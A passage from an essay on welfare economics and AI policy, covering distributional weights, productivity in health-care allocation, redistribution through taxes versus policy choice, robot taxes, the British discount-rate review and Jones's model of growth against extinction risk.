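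In the comments, John Halstead rejects the accusation as baseless. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a director of a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, explains that Torres was using "white supremacy" in an academic sense, to mean a system in which white people benefit from and maintain the legacy of colonial privilege. Ó hÉigeartaigh considers even that charge too serious to make without very strong evidence, but he agrees that a field which started in elite British and American circles may have mistaken assumptions that people from other backgrounds should challenge.

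Belfield's answer works for research grants but less well for Beckstead's sentence about saving lives, because the first people to benefit would be living residents of rich countries. The reasoning doesn't mention race, and it would favour Singapore over Moldova. Still, colonial history is one reason why some countries are rich and others poor, so a rule that favours productive countries would often favour the descendants of people who gained from colonialism, even if nobody intended it. That is a good reason to require strong evidence before using such a rule, and to be suspicious when the people estimating usefulness come out near the top.

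### Whether a patient's usefulness should count

Doctors and philosophers have argued for decades about the same question in medicine. In 1962, a hospital in Seattle had room for 17 patients on its new kidney machines, while about 10,000 Americans a year were dying of kidney failure. A committee chose among medically suitable candidates partly by their education, occupation, income and capacity to help others. *Are Indirect Benefits Relevant to Health Care Allocation Decisions?* (du Toit and Millum, 2016) contrasts this "God Committee" with today's American system for allocating donated organs, which considers medical factors, waiting time and distance, but not how useful a patient is to others.

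The philosopher Dan Brock's *Separate spheres and indirect benefits* distinguishes two questions. The "separate spheres" question is whether a health service should count only health, or also things like economic output. The indirect benefits question is whether it should count benefits to people other than the patient. Suppose there is enough medicine to save either two patients or one surgeon, who would then save five others. Those five lives would be an indirect health benefit of treating the surgeon.

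Brock thinks preferring the surgeon would be unfair. Patients who need a treatment equally have equal claims to it, even if treating one of them would also help someone else. The same applies to a choice between employed and retired patients with the same illness. Brock thinks the good done for others might still be large enough to justify the choice, but it would remain unfair to the patients who lose out.

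A second objection comes from Immanuel Kant's principle that we should never treat people merely as means. Brock reports that the philosopher Frances Kamm applies this principle to the people turned away, who go without treatment because they are no use to anyone else. The surgeon gets treatment and is glad of it. Kamm allows an exception when one patient can carry part of the drug to another who needs it, because the drug still serves its intended purpose.

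du Toit and Millum reply with two patients, one of whom has a sick child who will die without that parent's care. If the hospital ignores indirect benefits, the child's life doesn't count at all, which is hardly equal concern for everyone. They also show that counting indirect benefits doesn't always favour the better off. After a road accident, a manual labourer loses more work than an office worker with the same injury, so counting the effects on their families would favour the labourer. Lippert-Rasmussen and Lauridsen (2010), in *Justice and the allocation of healthcare resources*, reject the objections from fairness, from Kant and from equal moral worth. They think health managers should sometimes accept worse health results when this serves more urgent interests elsewhere.

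The example of the sick child is convincing, but it supports something narrower than a general weight for productivity. The child would lose as much as the patient, whereas everyone else may gain only a few cents each when an employed patient goes back to work. du Toit and Millum leave open whether benefits that small, or economic benefits of any kind, should influence who gets treatment. Cost-benefit analysis routinely adds up small sums for millions of people, so there is no principled reason to leave them out of *k*. Including them is easier to accept for policies that move money than for decisions about who lives.

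Existing practice roughly distinguishes people who can save others from people who contribute more to the economy. Pandemic plans often give vaccines first to health workers and vaccine makers, because they can save other people, but not to the highest taxpayers. *Is the Link Between Health and Wealth Considered in Decision Making?* (2015) found through interviews that Sweden was the only country studied that regularly counted the wider economic effects of health care. British and Australian interviewees worried that doing so would discriminate against people who can't work.

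*Does productivity influence priority setting?* (Lindholm, Löfroth and Rosén, 2008), a Swedish study, ranked ways of preventing heart disease under a fixed budget, first counting only the health service's costs and then adding society's. About 90% of the patient groups got treatment either way. Adding society's costs mainly excluded elderly women, while counting only the health service's mainly excluded middle-aged men, although the women had a higher risk of disease and generally lower incomes. Giving extra weight to people whose gains help others can therefore conflict with giving extra weight to people in greater need.

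Brock also warns that prejudice can affect estimates of usefulness. People tend to undervalue work done at home, mostly by women, compared with paid work. If *k* were measured by wages, someone caring full time for a disabled parent would have a *k* of zero, and a well-paid salesman whose sales all came from competitors would seem to help everybody. *Guidance on priority setting in health care (GPS-Health)* (2014) advises decision-makers at least to check whether an analysis already counts productivity gains, though it doesn't settle the dispute. A health ministry deciding who gets a scarce AI diagnostic service could start with that check.

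### If AI does more of the research

High pay and large spillovers sometimes go together because skilled people make discoveries. The evidence on innovation comes from a time when people did nearly all of it, so we can only infer whether this will continue as AI takes over more research.

If AI systems do most research, the benefits to others will probably depend more on who pays for computing power and what they use it for. A dollar from a nurse's pension fund could then buy the same research as a dollar from a company's founder. That would be a reason to favour investment over consumption, whoever invests, and would weaken the case for favouring productive people. Sumner makes the related point that today's rich may help others with what they invest but not necessarily with what they spend on themselves.

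Income could also become a worse sign of productivity. Philip Trammell argues that once AI can truly substitute for labour, nearly everything will eventually belong to the people who were richest when that happened, or to their heirs, unless governments tax capital heavily. A high income would then mostly reflect what someone's family had owned. An heir who paid for vaccine research would still have a large *k*, but an analyst couldn't infer it from the heir's income.

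The opposite could happen for a small number of people. A good scientist who directs a thousand AI systems might do far more for others than any scientist today, and anything that helped this person work would be extremely valuable. But that would justify giving the scientist computers, time and perhaps a visa, rather than giving extra weight to benefits for everyone who earns $150,000.

The research also has to be beneficial. In the version of the invented policy where the winners put a tenth of their gain into research, the policy passes at η = 1 because each research dollar is worth $3 to others, and it would break even at about $2.06. Someone who thinks faster AI research raises the risk of a catastrophe could put the value far below that, or even below zero, in which case the winners' investment would count against the policy.

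## Redistributing through taxes instead of weights

An economist can accept that a dollar does more good for a poorer person and still leave weights out of the analysis because they think taxes and transfers are a cheaper way to help.

### Why a redistributive rule costs more than a tax

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax*, explain why spreading redistribution over many policies, instead of using taxes alone, doesn't make it discourage work any less. Suppose high earners pay 30% income tax, and a wasteful legal rule takes another 1% of their income for the poor. Someone who earns an extra $100 keeps $69. If the government replaces the rule with an efficient one and raises the tax to 31%, that person still keeps $69 and has the same reason to work. The poor can get the same money without the waste caused by the old rule.

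Kaplow and Shavell also give a longer example about accidents. Under an efficient rule, people pay for the harm they cause, and accidents cost each person $1,000 a year on average. Now suppose courts charge rich people more for the same harm and poor people less. The rich then take too much care and the poor too little, which raises the average cost to $1,250 if incomes are spread evenly between zero and $100,000. The government can get the same distribution by going back to the efficient rule and changing the income tax:

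| Yearly payments | Income of $0 | Income of $100,000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redistributive rule: tax | −$2,000 | $18,000 | $8,000 |
| Redistributive rule: accident costs | $500 | $2,000 | $1,250 |
| Efficient rule: tax | −$2,500 | $19,000 | $8,250 |
| Efficient rule: accident costs | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Someone with no income comes out $1,500 ahead either way, and someone on $100,000 pays $20,000 either way. People at every income in between also end up with the same amount either way, so nobody works more or less. But the government collects an extra $250 per person, which it can share out so that everyone gains.

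### The proof for government programmes

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *Distributional Objectives Should Affect Taxes but Not Program Choice or Design*, had already proved a similar result for public programmes. In their model, the government can see what people earn but not how able they are or how much leisure they take. The proof works like this:

1. A programme costs the government *C* and brings benefits worth *B* in total. Someone's share of the benefits depends on their income.
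2. The government raises the tax at each income by exactly what the programme is worth to someone on that income.
3. The benefit and the tax cancel out. Everyone faces the same choices as before, works as much as before and is equally well off.
4. The government has collected *B* and spent *C*, so it has *B* − *C* left to give to whomever it likes.

A programme with a larger *B* − *C* therefore leaves more to redistribute, whoever first receives its benefits. If a rival programme does more for the poor but has a smaller *B* − *C*, the government can choose the first programme, match the rival's distribution through taxes, and still have money left. This holds however much priority someone gives to the worse off, even if they care only about the very poorest.

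Under the invented policy, the government could cover the losses and give the remaining $7bn to the lower-income group. Someone with an η of 2 would then approve of the policy as readily as someone with an η of 0.

### When the tax can't cancel the benefit

The proof assumes that one government sets taxes and programmes together, sees every income accurately and doesn't have to worry about people moving abroad. It also assumes that each person's hourly pay doesn't depend on what others do. Hylland and Zeckhauser warn against reading the result as a firm policy recommendation.

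They also show that the proof fails if the benefit depends on something other than income, such as ability. Suppose AI makes gifted programmers better off even if they work short hours. A programmer who earns less will pay less of the new tax but keep the whole benefit, so the tax discourages work. The same problem arises if the government taxes the higher-income group's earnings to recover gains from shares its members would own anyway.

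Income taxes also can't target compensation precisely when people on the same income gain or lose different amounts. If the $5bn loss falls on 50 million people at $100 each, a $100 tax cut for everyone on $25,000 makes up for it. If it falls on 500,000 of them at $10,000 each, a tax cut based on income can't be limited to those who lost. To cover every loss this way, the government would have to give $10,000 to all 50 million, which would cost $500bn. Avoiding that would take a separate programme to identify the people who lost work, and such programmes miss some people and pay others by mistake.

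Some exceptions have little to do with rich and poor. Kaplow and Shavell accept that the government can reduce the disincentive to work by taxing things people enjoy in their free time. That would be a reason to tax some AI entertainment, whoever watches it. Doligalski, Dworczak and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design*, find that even a well-designed income tax is enough on its own only if people's tastes meet certain conditions. Otherwise, price controls or free services may be worthwhile. For example, if people who need a free medical chatbot tend to be worse off than others on the same income, paying for the chatbot could reach them when a tax cut wouldn't.

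### What it costs to deliver a dollar

Because taxes usually discourage some work, the winners have to give up more than a dollar for each dollar that reaches the losers. In the invented policy, the winners can afford to compensate the losers in full if each dollar delivered costs them less than $2.40, the policy's break-even ratio.

Hendren estimated the cost of redistributing through taxes in the United States, using every income tax return from 2012 and existing research on how people respond to taxes. A tax rise that costs people at the top $1 brings in only about 65 cents, because they respond by earning less and so pay less tax. Giving $1 to low earners costs the government about $1.15, because some of them change how much they earn to get a larger tax credit. People at the top therefore have to lose about $1.77 for people at the bottom to gain $1 (1.15 divided by 0.65).

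At that price, fully compensating the losers costs the winners $8.8bn and leaves them with $3.2bn. In Hendren's main estimate, the weights never differ by more than a factor of 2, so the winners could afford full compensation whatever the income levels of the two groups.

Hendren uses these costs as distributional weights. Each dollar gained by people at the top counts as 65 cents, and each dollar lost by people at the bottom counts as $1.15. The invented policy's gain is then worth $7.8bn and its loss $5.75bn, so it passes by about $2bn. With utility weights at η = 1, it failed by $6bn.

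Rejecting the policy would help the lower-income group by saving them $5bn, but it would cost the higher-income group their $12bn gain, or $2.40 for each dollar saved. The tax system can provide the same help for $1.77 per dollar, so the government should approve the policy and use taxes to help the lower-income group. If the higher-income group's gain were only $8bn, rejection would cost $1.60 per dollar saved, which is less than using taxes. The policy would then fail a test using Hendren's weights, although its unweighted net benefit would be $3bn.

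These results depend on how strongly high earners respond to taxes. Hendren's main estimate assumes they earn about 3% more if they keep 10% more of each extra dollar. If they earned 5% more, the same formula would put the weight at the top at about 0.42, and delivering a dollar would cost roughly $2.80. The winners then couldn't fully compensate the losers. Hendren also cites a French study in which the weight at the top was close to zero, meaning higher taxes on the rich would raise almost nothing. A large policy may also change the weights, because the last dollar of a big tax rise can cost more than the first.

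### Why these weights are usually milder

A utility weight measures how much good a dollar does, while Hendren's weight measures how much it costs to transfer a dollar through taxes. The two weights would be equal if the government had already redistributed as much as a utilitarian would want, because it would have raised taxes on the rich until one more transfer did no more good than harm.

If η is 1, American taxes stop well short of that point. The lower-income group's weight is six times the higher-income group's, yet delivering a dollar to the lower-income group costs at most about two dollars. Even if the cost between these two groups is the full $1.77, current taxes imply an η of only about 0.32. Someone who accepts an η of 1 should therefore want higher taxes on the rich and larger transfers, whether or not the AI policy goes ahead.

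The two sets of weights can lead to different conclusions about the invented policy because they apply to different questions. Utility weights are right for judging the policy on its own, with the lower-income group left $5bn worse off. Hendren's weights test whether the policy and a tax change together could leave everyone better off, so they don't justify the policy without the tax change. Hendren himself says that appealing to an improvement for everyone requires someone to make the transfers.

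### Compensation that nobody pays

The legal scholars Zachary Liscow and Cass Sunstein object that the transfers often don't happen. Legislatures don't revise the tax schedule each time an agency approves a project. If the agency always chooses the project with the largest unweighted total and nobody adjusts taxes afterwards, people with more money to spend keep getting more of what the government provides.

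Trade is the best-studied example. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared American local labour markets that faced different amounts of competition from Chinese imports between 1990 and 2007. For every extra $1,000 of imports per worker, household pay fell by about $549 a year per working-age adult, while government benefits rose by about $58 per resident. The benefits figure is averaged over more people, so benefits replaced between a tenth and a sixth of the lost pay. These figures leave out what people saved because goods became cheaper, but most of that saving went to people who had not lost pay.

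The United States had a programme for these workers, Trade Adjustment Assistance, but it accounted for only about 23 cents of the $58. It seems to have helped the people it reached. Benjamin Hyman compared workers whose applications went to more and less lenient officials, and found that those who were accepted earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years. Congress let the programme's authority to accept new groups of workers lapse in July 2022.

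The table shows how much partial compensation would change the invented policy, if each dollar delivered costs the winners $1.77 and η is 1:

| Share of the loss compensated | Higher-income group | Lower-income group | Weighted net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +$12.0bn | −$5.0bn | −$6.0bn |
| A tenth | +$11.1bn | −$4.5bn | −$5.3bn |
| Half | +$7.6bn | −$2.5bn | −$2.5bn |
| All | +$3.2bn | $0 | +$1.1bn |

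The policy breaks even when the winners cover about 85% of the loss if η is 1, or about 93% if η is 1.3. The same percentages apply to the chance that the government keeps a promise of full compensation, so a minister who accepts an η of 1 should approve the policy only if that chance is at least 85%. Given the experience with trade, an estimate that high would be very optimistic for a promise that isn't yet law.

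Hylland and Zeckhauser anticipated part of this objection. They wrote that if governments made decisions about taxes and programmes separately, people who wanted more equality should pursue it in both. They also noted that richer voters may agree to pay for poor people's housing but not to give them the same amount in cash. Liscow argues that voters judge taxes, transport and housing by different standards, so those who refuse to raise taxes on the rich may still support helping poor people in other ways. It could then be reasonable to turn down a policy with $7bn of net benefit in the hope of a fairer one, but only if the fairer one has a chance of passing.

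### Which part of government should redistribute

The law professor David Weisbach, who opposes weights, sees the dispute as one about how to divide the work of government. Tax and welfare officials can see a household's whole income, but an agency that regulates cars can see only what its own rules do. If fifty agencies each weighted their own decisions, nobody would oversee the combined effect, and they might help some poor households several times and others never.

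This is a good argument for leaving redistribution to specialists who are doing the job, but it is much weaker if the legislature won't let them act. Kaplow and Shavell reply that legislators would probably notice if courts redistributed a significant amount, and could then cut transfers or change the rules. The poor might then gain little, and the waste would remain.

The division of labour matters less when the legislature passes the AI policy, because it can put the compensation in the same law, so that neither takes effect without the other. An agency usually can't change taxes, but it can publish the $2.40 figure next to its estimate of what compensation would cost, and report whether any existing programme will pay it. Elected politicians can then see how much they would have to spend to make the unweighted result a fair basis for the decision.

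### A small tax on robots

AI could undermine the assumption that policies leave people's hourly pay unchanged. If a robot lowers warehouse workers' wages, a tax on the robot can raise those wages again, which an income tax can't do directly. An income tax treats a warehouse worker and a nurse who each earn $40,000 the same, even though only the warehouse worker competes with the robot.

In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Costinot and Werning (2022) work out how large a robot tax should be when the government also has an income tax. By raising low wages relative to high ones, a robot tax lets the government redistribute less through the income tax and so discourage less work. But it also makes firms use fewer robots than would be efficient. Their main formula balances these effects while keeping people at each point in the income distribution as well off as before, so it doesn't require a view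 about how bad inequality is, though it does require an estimate of how robots change wages at different incomes.

Dizikes (2022), in *Should we tax robots?*, reports a small robot tax of 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value, or $1,000 to $3,700 on a $100,000 robot. The range for a tax on imports is 0.03% to 0.11%. Imports from China had an effect on American wages similar to that of robots, but trade is a much larger part of the economy, so each dollar of trade affects wages less. Werning describes people who want a steep robot tax as "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off".

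The tax may also need to fall as robots spread. In one version of Costinot and Werning's model, cheaper machines increase inequality, but each additional machine affects wages less, so the best tax falls even though the government cares most about the poorest households.

The estimates for robots rely on American data from 1990 to 2007, when one more robot per thousand workers lowered wages by about 0.4%. AI may affect different people. If it mostly lowers the pay of programmers and lawyers, the same reasoning could favour a small subsidy for AI instead of a tax. A tax of a few percent, or a small subsidy, is a much milder response than sixfold weights, which would make a government reject the invented policy outright. Anyone who rejects the policy because of its effect on wages would need to explain why a modest tax on the new systems wouldn't be better.

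### When there are fewer wages to tax

The case for taxes also assumes that the government will still be able to raise the money. Most rich countries rely heavily on taxing wages, and workers' share of income has been falling. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, calculate the most that a tax on wages could ever raise:

maximum revenue ÷ national output = labour share ÷ (1 + ε × labour share)

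Here ε (epsilon) measures how strongly people's working hours respond to their pay after tax. The formula comes from a simplified model that holds the amount of capital fixed. If ε is 0.5, it gives:

| Labour share of output | Tax rate that raises the most | Maximum revenue, share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 30% | 87% | 26% |
| 10% | 95% | 10% |

American taxes of all kinds currently raise about 25% of output. If labour's share of output were 30%, the government would need to tax wages at close to 87% to raise that much from wages alone. AI might make the economy so much larger that revenue still grew in dollars, but revenue would shrink relative to the incomes of the people who own the AI.

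Korinek and Lockwood would therefore rely more on taxing spending. A constant 25% tax on spending has the same effect as a 20% tax on both wages and existing wealth, because people pay it when they spend either one. Unlike a tax on ordinary investment returns, it doesn't penalise saving. Replacing all current American taxes with a tax on spending would require a rate of about 37.5%.

If few people worked for pay, redistribution could become cheaper, because taxes would have less work to discourage. In Korinek and Lockwood's model without labour, a tax on spending can equalise consumption without waste. The $1.77 would then fall towards $1, and compensation would be easier to afford. In practice, a very high tax rate would lead people to evade the tax or do more things for themselves, so the government might also have to tax the returns on capital.

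Taxing some AI profits may waste less than taxing wages, even now. Economists use "rent" to mean any return beyond what the owner needed to make the investment worthwhile, such as extra profit from a lack of competition, so taxing it shouldn't discourage the investment. If the whole $12bn gain were rent that the government could tax without waste, compensating the lower-income group would cost the winners about $5.75bn instead of $8.8bn. But rent is hard to tell apart from a reward for risk. A company that earns a huge profit on one AI model may have needed the prospect of that profit to justify investing in several that failed.

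Korinek and Lockwood also consider a later stage in which AI systems own most capital and use much of what they produce for their own purposes. Taxes on wages and on people's spending would then miss most of the economy. In their simplest model, which gives no weight to the AI systems' own goals, the government should take about 4% of the systems' capital each year, a common estimate of the rate at which people discount the future. A lower rate would let the capital grow faster and leave more for people later, so the right tax still depends on how much the country cares about the future.

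### Proposals to share the gains

Huynh, Mittal and Frank examined ways to fund governments in the age of AI in a 2025 report for the research group Convergence Analysis. In January 2026, Korinek and Lockwood compared several proposals, which differ a good deal in how well they would compensate people who lose from AI:

| Proposal | How it works | Main weakness as compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on AI services | People pay it when they buy AI output for their own use | Poorer users pay it too |
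| Tax on computing power or robots | Owners pay it on their equipment | It discourages useful investment |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The government owns shares in AI companies and spends the returns | It has to buy the shares before they become expensive |
| Windfall clause | A company promises to share exceptionally large profits | The promise is voluntary |
| Universal Basic Capital | Everyone owns a stake in AI companies | People who lost nothing get as much as people who lost their jobs |

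Korinek and Lockwood prefer taxing AI services to taxing equipment while people still do most of the consuming, provided that businesses are exempt. A hospital that had to pay tax on the AI it used might choose a worse method to avoid the tax. They also mention an argument by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz for taxing technologies that replace workers, so that companies develop more tools that help workers. Such a tax would stop working once labour had lost most of its value.

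An important advantage of shared ownership over a promise to raise taxes later is that the payments grow automatically if AI companies do well, which is also when wage taxes are likely to bring in less. Nobody has to pass a new law after the winners have become richer and more influential. But if the government buys shares at the market price, it has to raise the money first, and taxpayers share the loss if the companies fail.

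Shared ownership is also an imprecise way to compensate particular people. Suppose the country in the example has 200 million residents, and 50 million of them lose $100 each. A fund that pays everyone the same dividend needs $20bn a year to cover those losses, which is more than the policy's whole gain. If 500,000 people lose $10,000 each instead, a $100 dividend covers only 1% of each loss. A fund may still be a good way to spread AI wealth in general, but an analyst shouldn't treat it as full compensation for this policy's losses.

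Governments have done little of this. According to Dizikes, South Korea had reduced its incentives for firms to use robots by 2022, and EU policymakers had considered a robot tax but not adopted one. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, points out that the modern income tax and the value added tax were responses to major changes in the economy, though such responses sometimes came late. Delay matters because a call centre worker who loses a job in 2027 will get little from a fund that starts paying in 2040.

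### Losers in other countries

The argument for leaving redistribution to the tax system no longer holds if the winners and losers live in different countries. No government can tax an AI company's shareholders in California and lower the taxes of a call centre worker in Manila. Foreign aid is the closest substitute, but the main donor governments gave only about 0.33% of their national income in 2024, and most of that went to purposes other than compensating people for economic change.

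Suppose the invented policy also costs call centre workers abroad, who earn $5,000 each, a total of $500m a year. At η = 1, their loss counts as $5bn. Even if the winners fully compensate the lower-income group at home, the policy goes from a weighted gain of $1.1bn to a weighted loss of $3.9bn. An analyst who counts foreigners can't ignore the workers' loss by assuming that taxes will make up for it.

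Yet the winners could easily afford to pay these workers too. If raising each dollar of revenue costs the winners about $1.54 (1 divided by 0.65), sending $500m abroad would cost them about $770m plus delivery costs, and they would still have roughly $2.4bn. But nobody has both the power to collect the money and a duty to send it. A company could volunteer to pay by including foreign workers in a windfall clause, but the promise would have to cover ordinary profits too, since these workers could lose their jobs long before any company earned enough to trigger a windfall payment.

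## When the people who benefit later are much richer

A fund that shares out AI profits might make most of its payments decades from now. If AI has made people much richer by then, each dollar will do less for them than it would for someone today. Analysts already allow for this in the discount rate, the percentage they take off a benefit for each year people have to wait for it. Part of the discount rate is therefore a distributional weight, though textbooks usually treat the two as separate subjects.

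### The Ramsey rule

The UK bases its discount rate on a formula named after the economist Frank Ramsey:

discount rate = δ + (η × g)

Here δ (delta) is pure time preference, the preference for having wellbeing sooner regardless of how rich people are, and g is the annual growth rate of consumption per person. The examples below assume that people consume their whole income.

The rule follows from the falling value of money:

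1. With today's income as the reference, the utility weight of a dollar in the future is (today's income ÷ future income)^η.
2. If incomes grow by g a year, that fraction shrinks by about η × g a year.
3. If society also cares a little less about wellbeing for each year it has to wait, the value shrinks by a further δ a year.

The rule therefore gives less weight to benefits for a richer person in 2056, just as utility weights do for a richer person now. HM Treasury's guidance *Discounting* (2026) calls η × g the "wealth effect".

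Leaving out δ, a dollar to the average person in 30 years counts as:

| Growth per year | Income in 30 years, from $50,000 | η = 1 | η = 1.25 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $50,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2% | $91,000 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 5% | $216,000 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 10% | $872,000 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| 20% | $11.9m | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.00002 |

No large economy has grown by 20% a year for 30 years. If AI produced such growth, and η were 1.25, a policy would have to give the average person about $930 30 years from now to do as much good as giving the average person $1 today. A δ of 0.5% would reduce the value of the future benefit by another 14%.

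### People whom average growth hides

The weight of 0.001 is right only for someone whose income has grown with the average. Someone still on $50,000 in 30 years has a weight of 1, and someone on $25,000 has a weight of 2.4, however rich everyone else has become.

If average income grows by 20% a year but a tenth of the population stays on $50,000, a dollar spread evenly over everybody in 30 years is worth about 10 cents today. That is almost 100 times the value that a calculation based on average income would give. Nearly all of it comes from the share of the dollar that goes to the tenth whose income didn't grow. The correct discount rate for this dollar is about 8% a year, whereas the rate based on average growth is about 26%.

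The same thing happens to the invented policy. The table shows its gain and loss for a single year, 30 years from now, at η = 1.25, in dollars to a person on today's median income:

| Incomes over the 30 years | The $12bn gain counts as | The $5bn loss counts as | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's income grows | $3.0bn | $11.9bn | −$8.9bn |
| Both groups' incomes grow 2% a year | $1.4bn | $5.7bn | −$4.2bn |
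| Both groups' incomes grow 20% a year | $3m | $13m | −$10m |
| Only the higher-income group's income grows 20% a year | $3m | $11.9bn | −$11.9bn |

In the third row, everyone is so rich that the policy hardly matters. In the last row, the policy does more harm than it would today, and the break-even η falls from 0.49 to 0.12. An official who discounted both groups at the average rate would count the lower-income group's loss at about a thousandth of its true value.

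Differences between countries cause the same problem. HM Treasury warns that its discount rate may not suit foreign aid, partly because growth rates vary so much between countries. If AI made Britain rich but left incomes in another country unchanged, the wealth effect for people there would be zero.

### The review of the British discount rate

In June 2026, Freeman and Groom recommended changing most of the numbers in the British formula:

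| | February 2026 guidance | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| η across time | 1.0 | 1.25 |
| η across people | 1.3 | 1.25 |
| Growth per person | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Adjustment for rare disasters | none | −0.5% |
| Adjustment for risk | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Rate for the first 30 years | 3.5% | 3.0% |

The recommended values add up to 2.875%. Freeman and Groom compared the part before the risk adjustment, 1.875%, with government bond yields, a survey and other countries' guidance, and settled on 2%.

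The two values of η in the February guidance can contradict each other. At 2% growth, the median income doubles by about 2061, so someone who earns today's median income in 2061 will earn half the median for that year. If the official measures weights against the median of the same year, this person gets a distributional weight of 2^1.3, or 2.46. The wealth effect then halves it to 1.23. A dollar therefore counts 23% more for this person than for someone with the same income today. With 1.25 for both values, the two steps cancel out and the weight is 1.

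Freeman and Groom also want departments to use distributional weights routinely. They suggest letting the weights change over time where some regions grow faster than others, so that average growth doesn't hide people in places that fall behind.

The review's range of plausible growth rates, 1% to 1.75% a year, barely allows for an AI boom, and many people in its survey expected growth to fall to 1% over the next century. If growth reached 20% a year, a 3% discount rate would overstate the value of benefits to the average person in 30 years by a factor of several hundred. The review does advise the Treasury to revisit the discount rate early if growth forecasts change substantially.

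Benefits that arrive in a disaster get a lower discount rate, 1.5% instead of 3%. Pandemic preparation is an example, since it may do little in most years but help a great deal when people are suddenly poorer. If a disaster halves someone's income, a dollar becomes worth 2.4 times as much to them. At the lower rate, $1bn of benefits in 30 years counts as $640m, compared with $412m at 3%. A project to keep hospitals running after an AI-assisted attack on the power grid could plausibly qualify, although the Treasury would have to agree to the exception.

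For effects more than 125 years away, and for projects large enough to transform the economy, Freeman and Groom recommend that officials estimate wellbeing directly instead of relying on a standard discount rate. The review calls this explicit welfare analysis. One reason for it is that such projects "may even affect the growth rate of the economy itself". A national programme to speed up AI might do that, which would change the discount rate officials were using to judge it.

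The Treasury announced the cut to 3% in September 2026, as Parashuraman reported for Reuters. According to the University of York (2026), ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part, and promised to review the rate every five years. The new rate alone doesn't show which η the Treasury prefers, because keeping η at 1 and lowering growth to 1.5% would also give 3%.

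### When nobody knows how fast incomes will grow

British officials also use lower discount rates for more distant years, because nobody knows how fast the economy will grow. To allow for this uncertainty, an analyst has to average the weights across possible futures rather than the growth rates.

Suppose incomes are equally likely to grow by 2% or 20% a year. At η = 1.25, the weights after 30 years are 0.48 and 0.001, which average about 0.24. Using the average growth rate of 11% instead would give a weight of only 0.02. The slow-growth case accounts for nearly all of the average weight because an extra dollar is worth much more when people are less rich.

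This effect gets stronger with time. In the example, the discount rate that matches the average weight is 13% over one year, 4.9% a year over 30 years and 3.2% a year over 100 years. A benefit that would still be useful without the AI boom can therefore be worth paying for, even if the boom is as likely as not.

Freeman and Groom found that ordinary ups and downs in British consumption since 1830 were too small to lower the long-run discount rate much. The rate falls noticeably only if the country's pattern of growth might change persistently. They had slower growth in mind, but explosive growth would be a much bigger change of the same kind.

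People who care about the far future often object more to δ than to η. At 0.5% a year, δ reduces the value of wellbeing by 39% over a century and by more than 99% over a millennium, whereas η gives future people less weight only if they are richer, and more weight if they are poorer. The February guidance told officials to repeat the calculation without δ if a project's effects lasted more than 50 years, because the Stern Review of climate change had argued against using δ when a policy moves a lot of wealth from future people to present ones. Freeman and Groom would drop this test and publish the undiscounted benefits for each year instead.

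### Comparing whole futures

Utility weights work only for small changes, so they fail if a policy multiplies someone's income many times. Suppose AI raises someone's income from $50,000 to $11.9 million a year. At η = 1.25, the gain could count as:

| Method | Value of the gain |
|---|---|
| Weight at the old income | $11.8m |
| Average of the old and new weights | $5.9m |
| Difference in total wellbeing | $149,000 |
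| Weight at the new income | $13,000 |

Only the third figure is right. It uses the utility function to add up the value of every dollar between the two incomes, then converts the total into dollars for someone with an income of $50,000. Averaging the old and new weights, as Fleurbaey and Hammitt suggest for larger changes, gives a result about 40 times too high here because the weight is close to zero for most of the extra dollars.

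To compare whole futures this way, an analyst can:

1. Describe each possible future, including how likely it is, how many people live in it and what incomes they have.
2. Convert each person's income into wellbeing with the utility function.
3. If the number of survivors differs, decide how much a year of life is worth at today's income.
4. Add up wellbeing over people and years, and average over the possible futures.

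An analyst who wants to discount the total should use only δ. The utility function already allows for people becoming richer, so the full Ramsey rate would count that twice.

Suppose a government must choose between two paths for AI. On the fast path, 90% of people become ten times as rich and the other 10% lose half their income. On the slower path, everyone becomes five times as rich. Average income on the fast path is nearly twice that on the slower one. If everyone starts on $50,000, the fast path is better by this measure when η is below about 1.6, and the slower path is better when η is higher. Both 1.25 and 2 are within the range of published estimates, so the evidence on η doesn't settle this choice.

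If η is above 1, there is also a limit to how much wellbeing money can bring. The table shows the gain from becoming richer, measured in years of today's median income:

| Income rises to | η = 1 | η = 1.25 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the median | 2.30 | 1.75 | 0.90 |
| 100 times | 4.61 | 2.74 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 times | 6.91 | 3.29 | 0.999 |
| Without limit | No maximum | 4.00 | 1.00 |

At η = 2, becoming ten times as rich gives someone 90% of the welfare gain they could get from unlimited wealth. This matters a great deal if the way they get richer might also kill them.

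### Jones's models of growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones has modelled how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth from AI. In the simplest version, society has to choose the best time to stop using AI. Income grows quickly until then, but each year there is a small chance that AI kills everyone. After that, the risk disappears and income stays constant.

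Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

growth ÷ yearly risk > value of a year of life ÷ yearly income

Suppose growth is 10% a year, the risk is 1% a year, and a year of life is worth six years' income. For someone who earns $50,000, a year of life is then worth $300,000, roughly what a $10 million value of a statistical life implies for a person with 33 years left. Growth divided by risk is 10, which is greater than 6, so society should start using AI.

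As people get richer, the right side rises. They have more to live for, and an extra 10% of income adds less to their lives. If *c* is income as a multiple of today's, the right side is 6 + ln(*c*) at η = 1. For other values of η, it is

(6 + 1 ÷ (η − 1)) × *c*^(η − 1) − 1 ÷ (η − 1)

Society should stop when this reaches 10:

| η | Best time to stop | Income by then | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
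| 1 | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 1.25 | 13 years | 3.8 times | 13% |
| 1.5 | 8 years | 2.3 times | 8% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.6 times | 4% |

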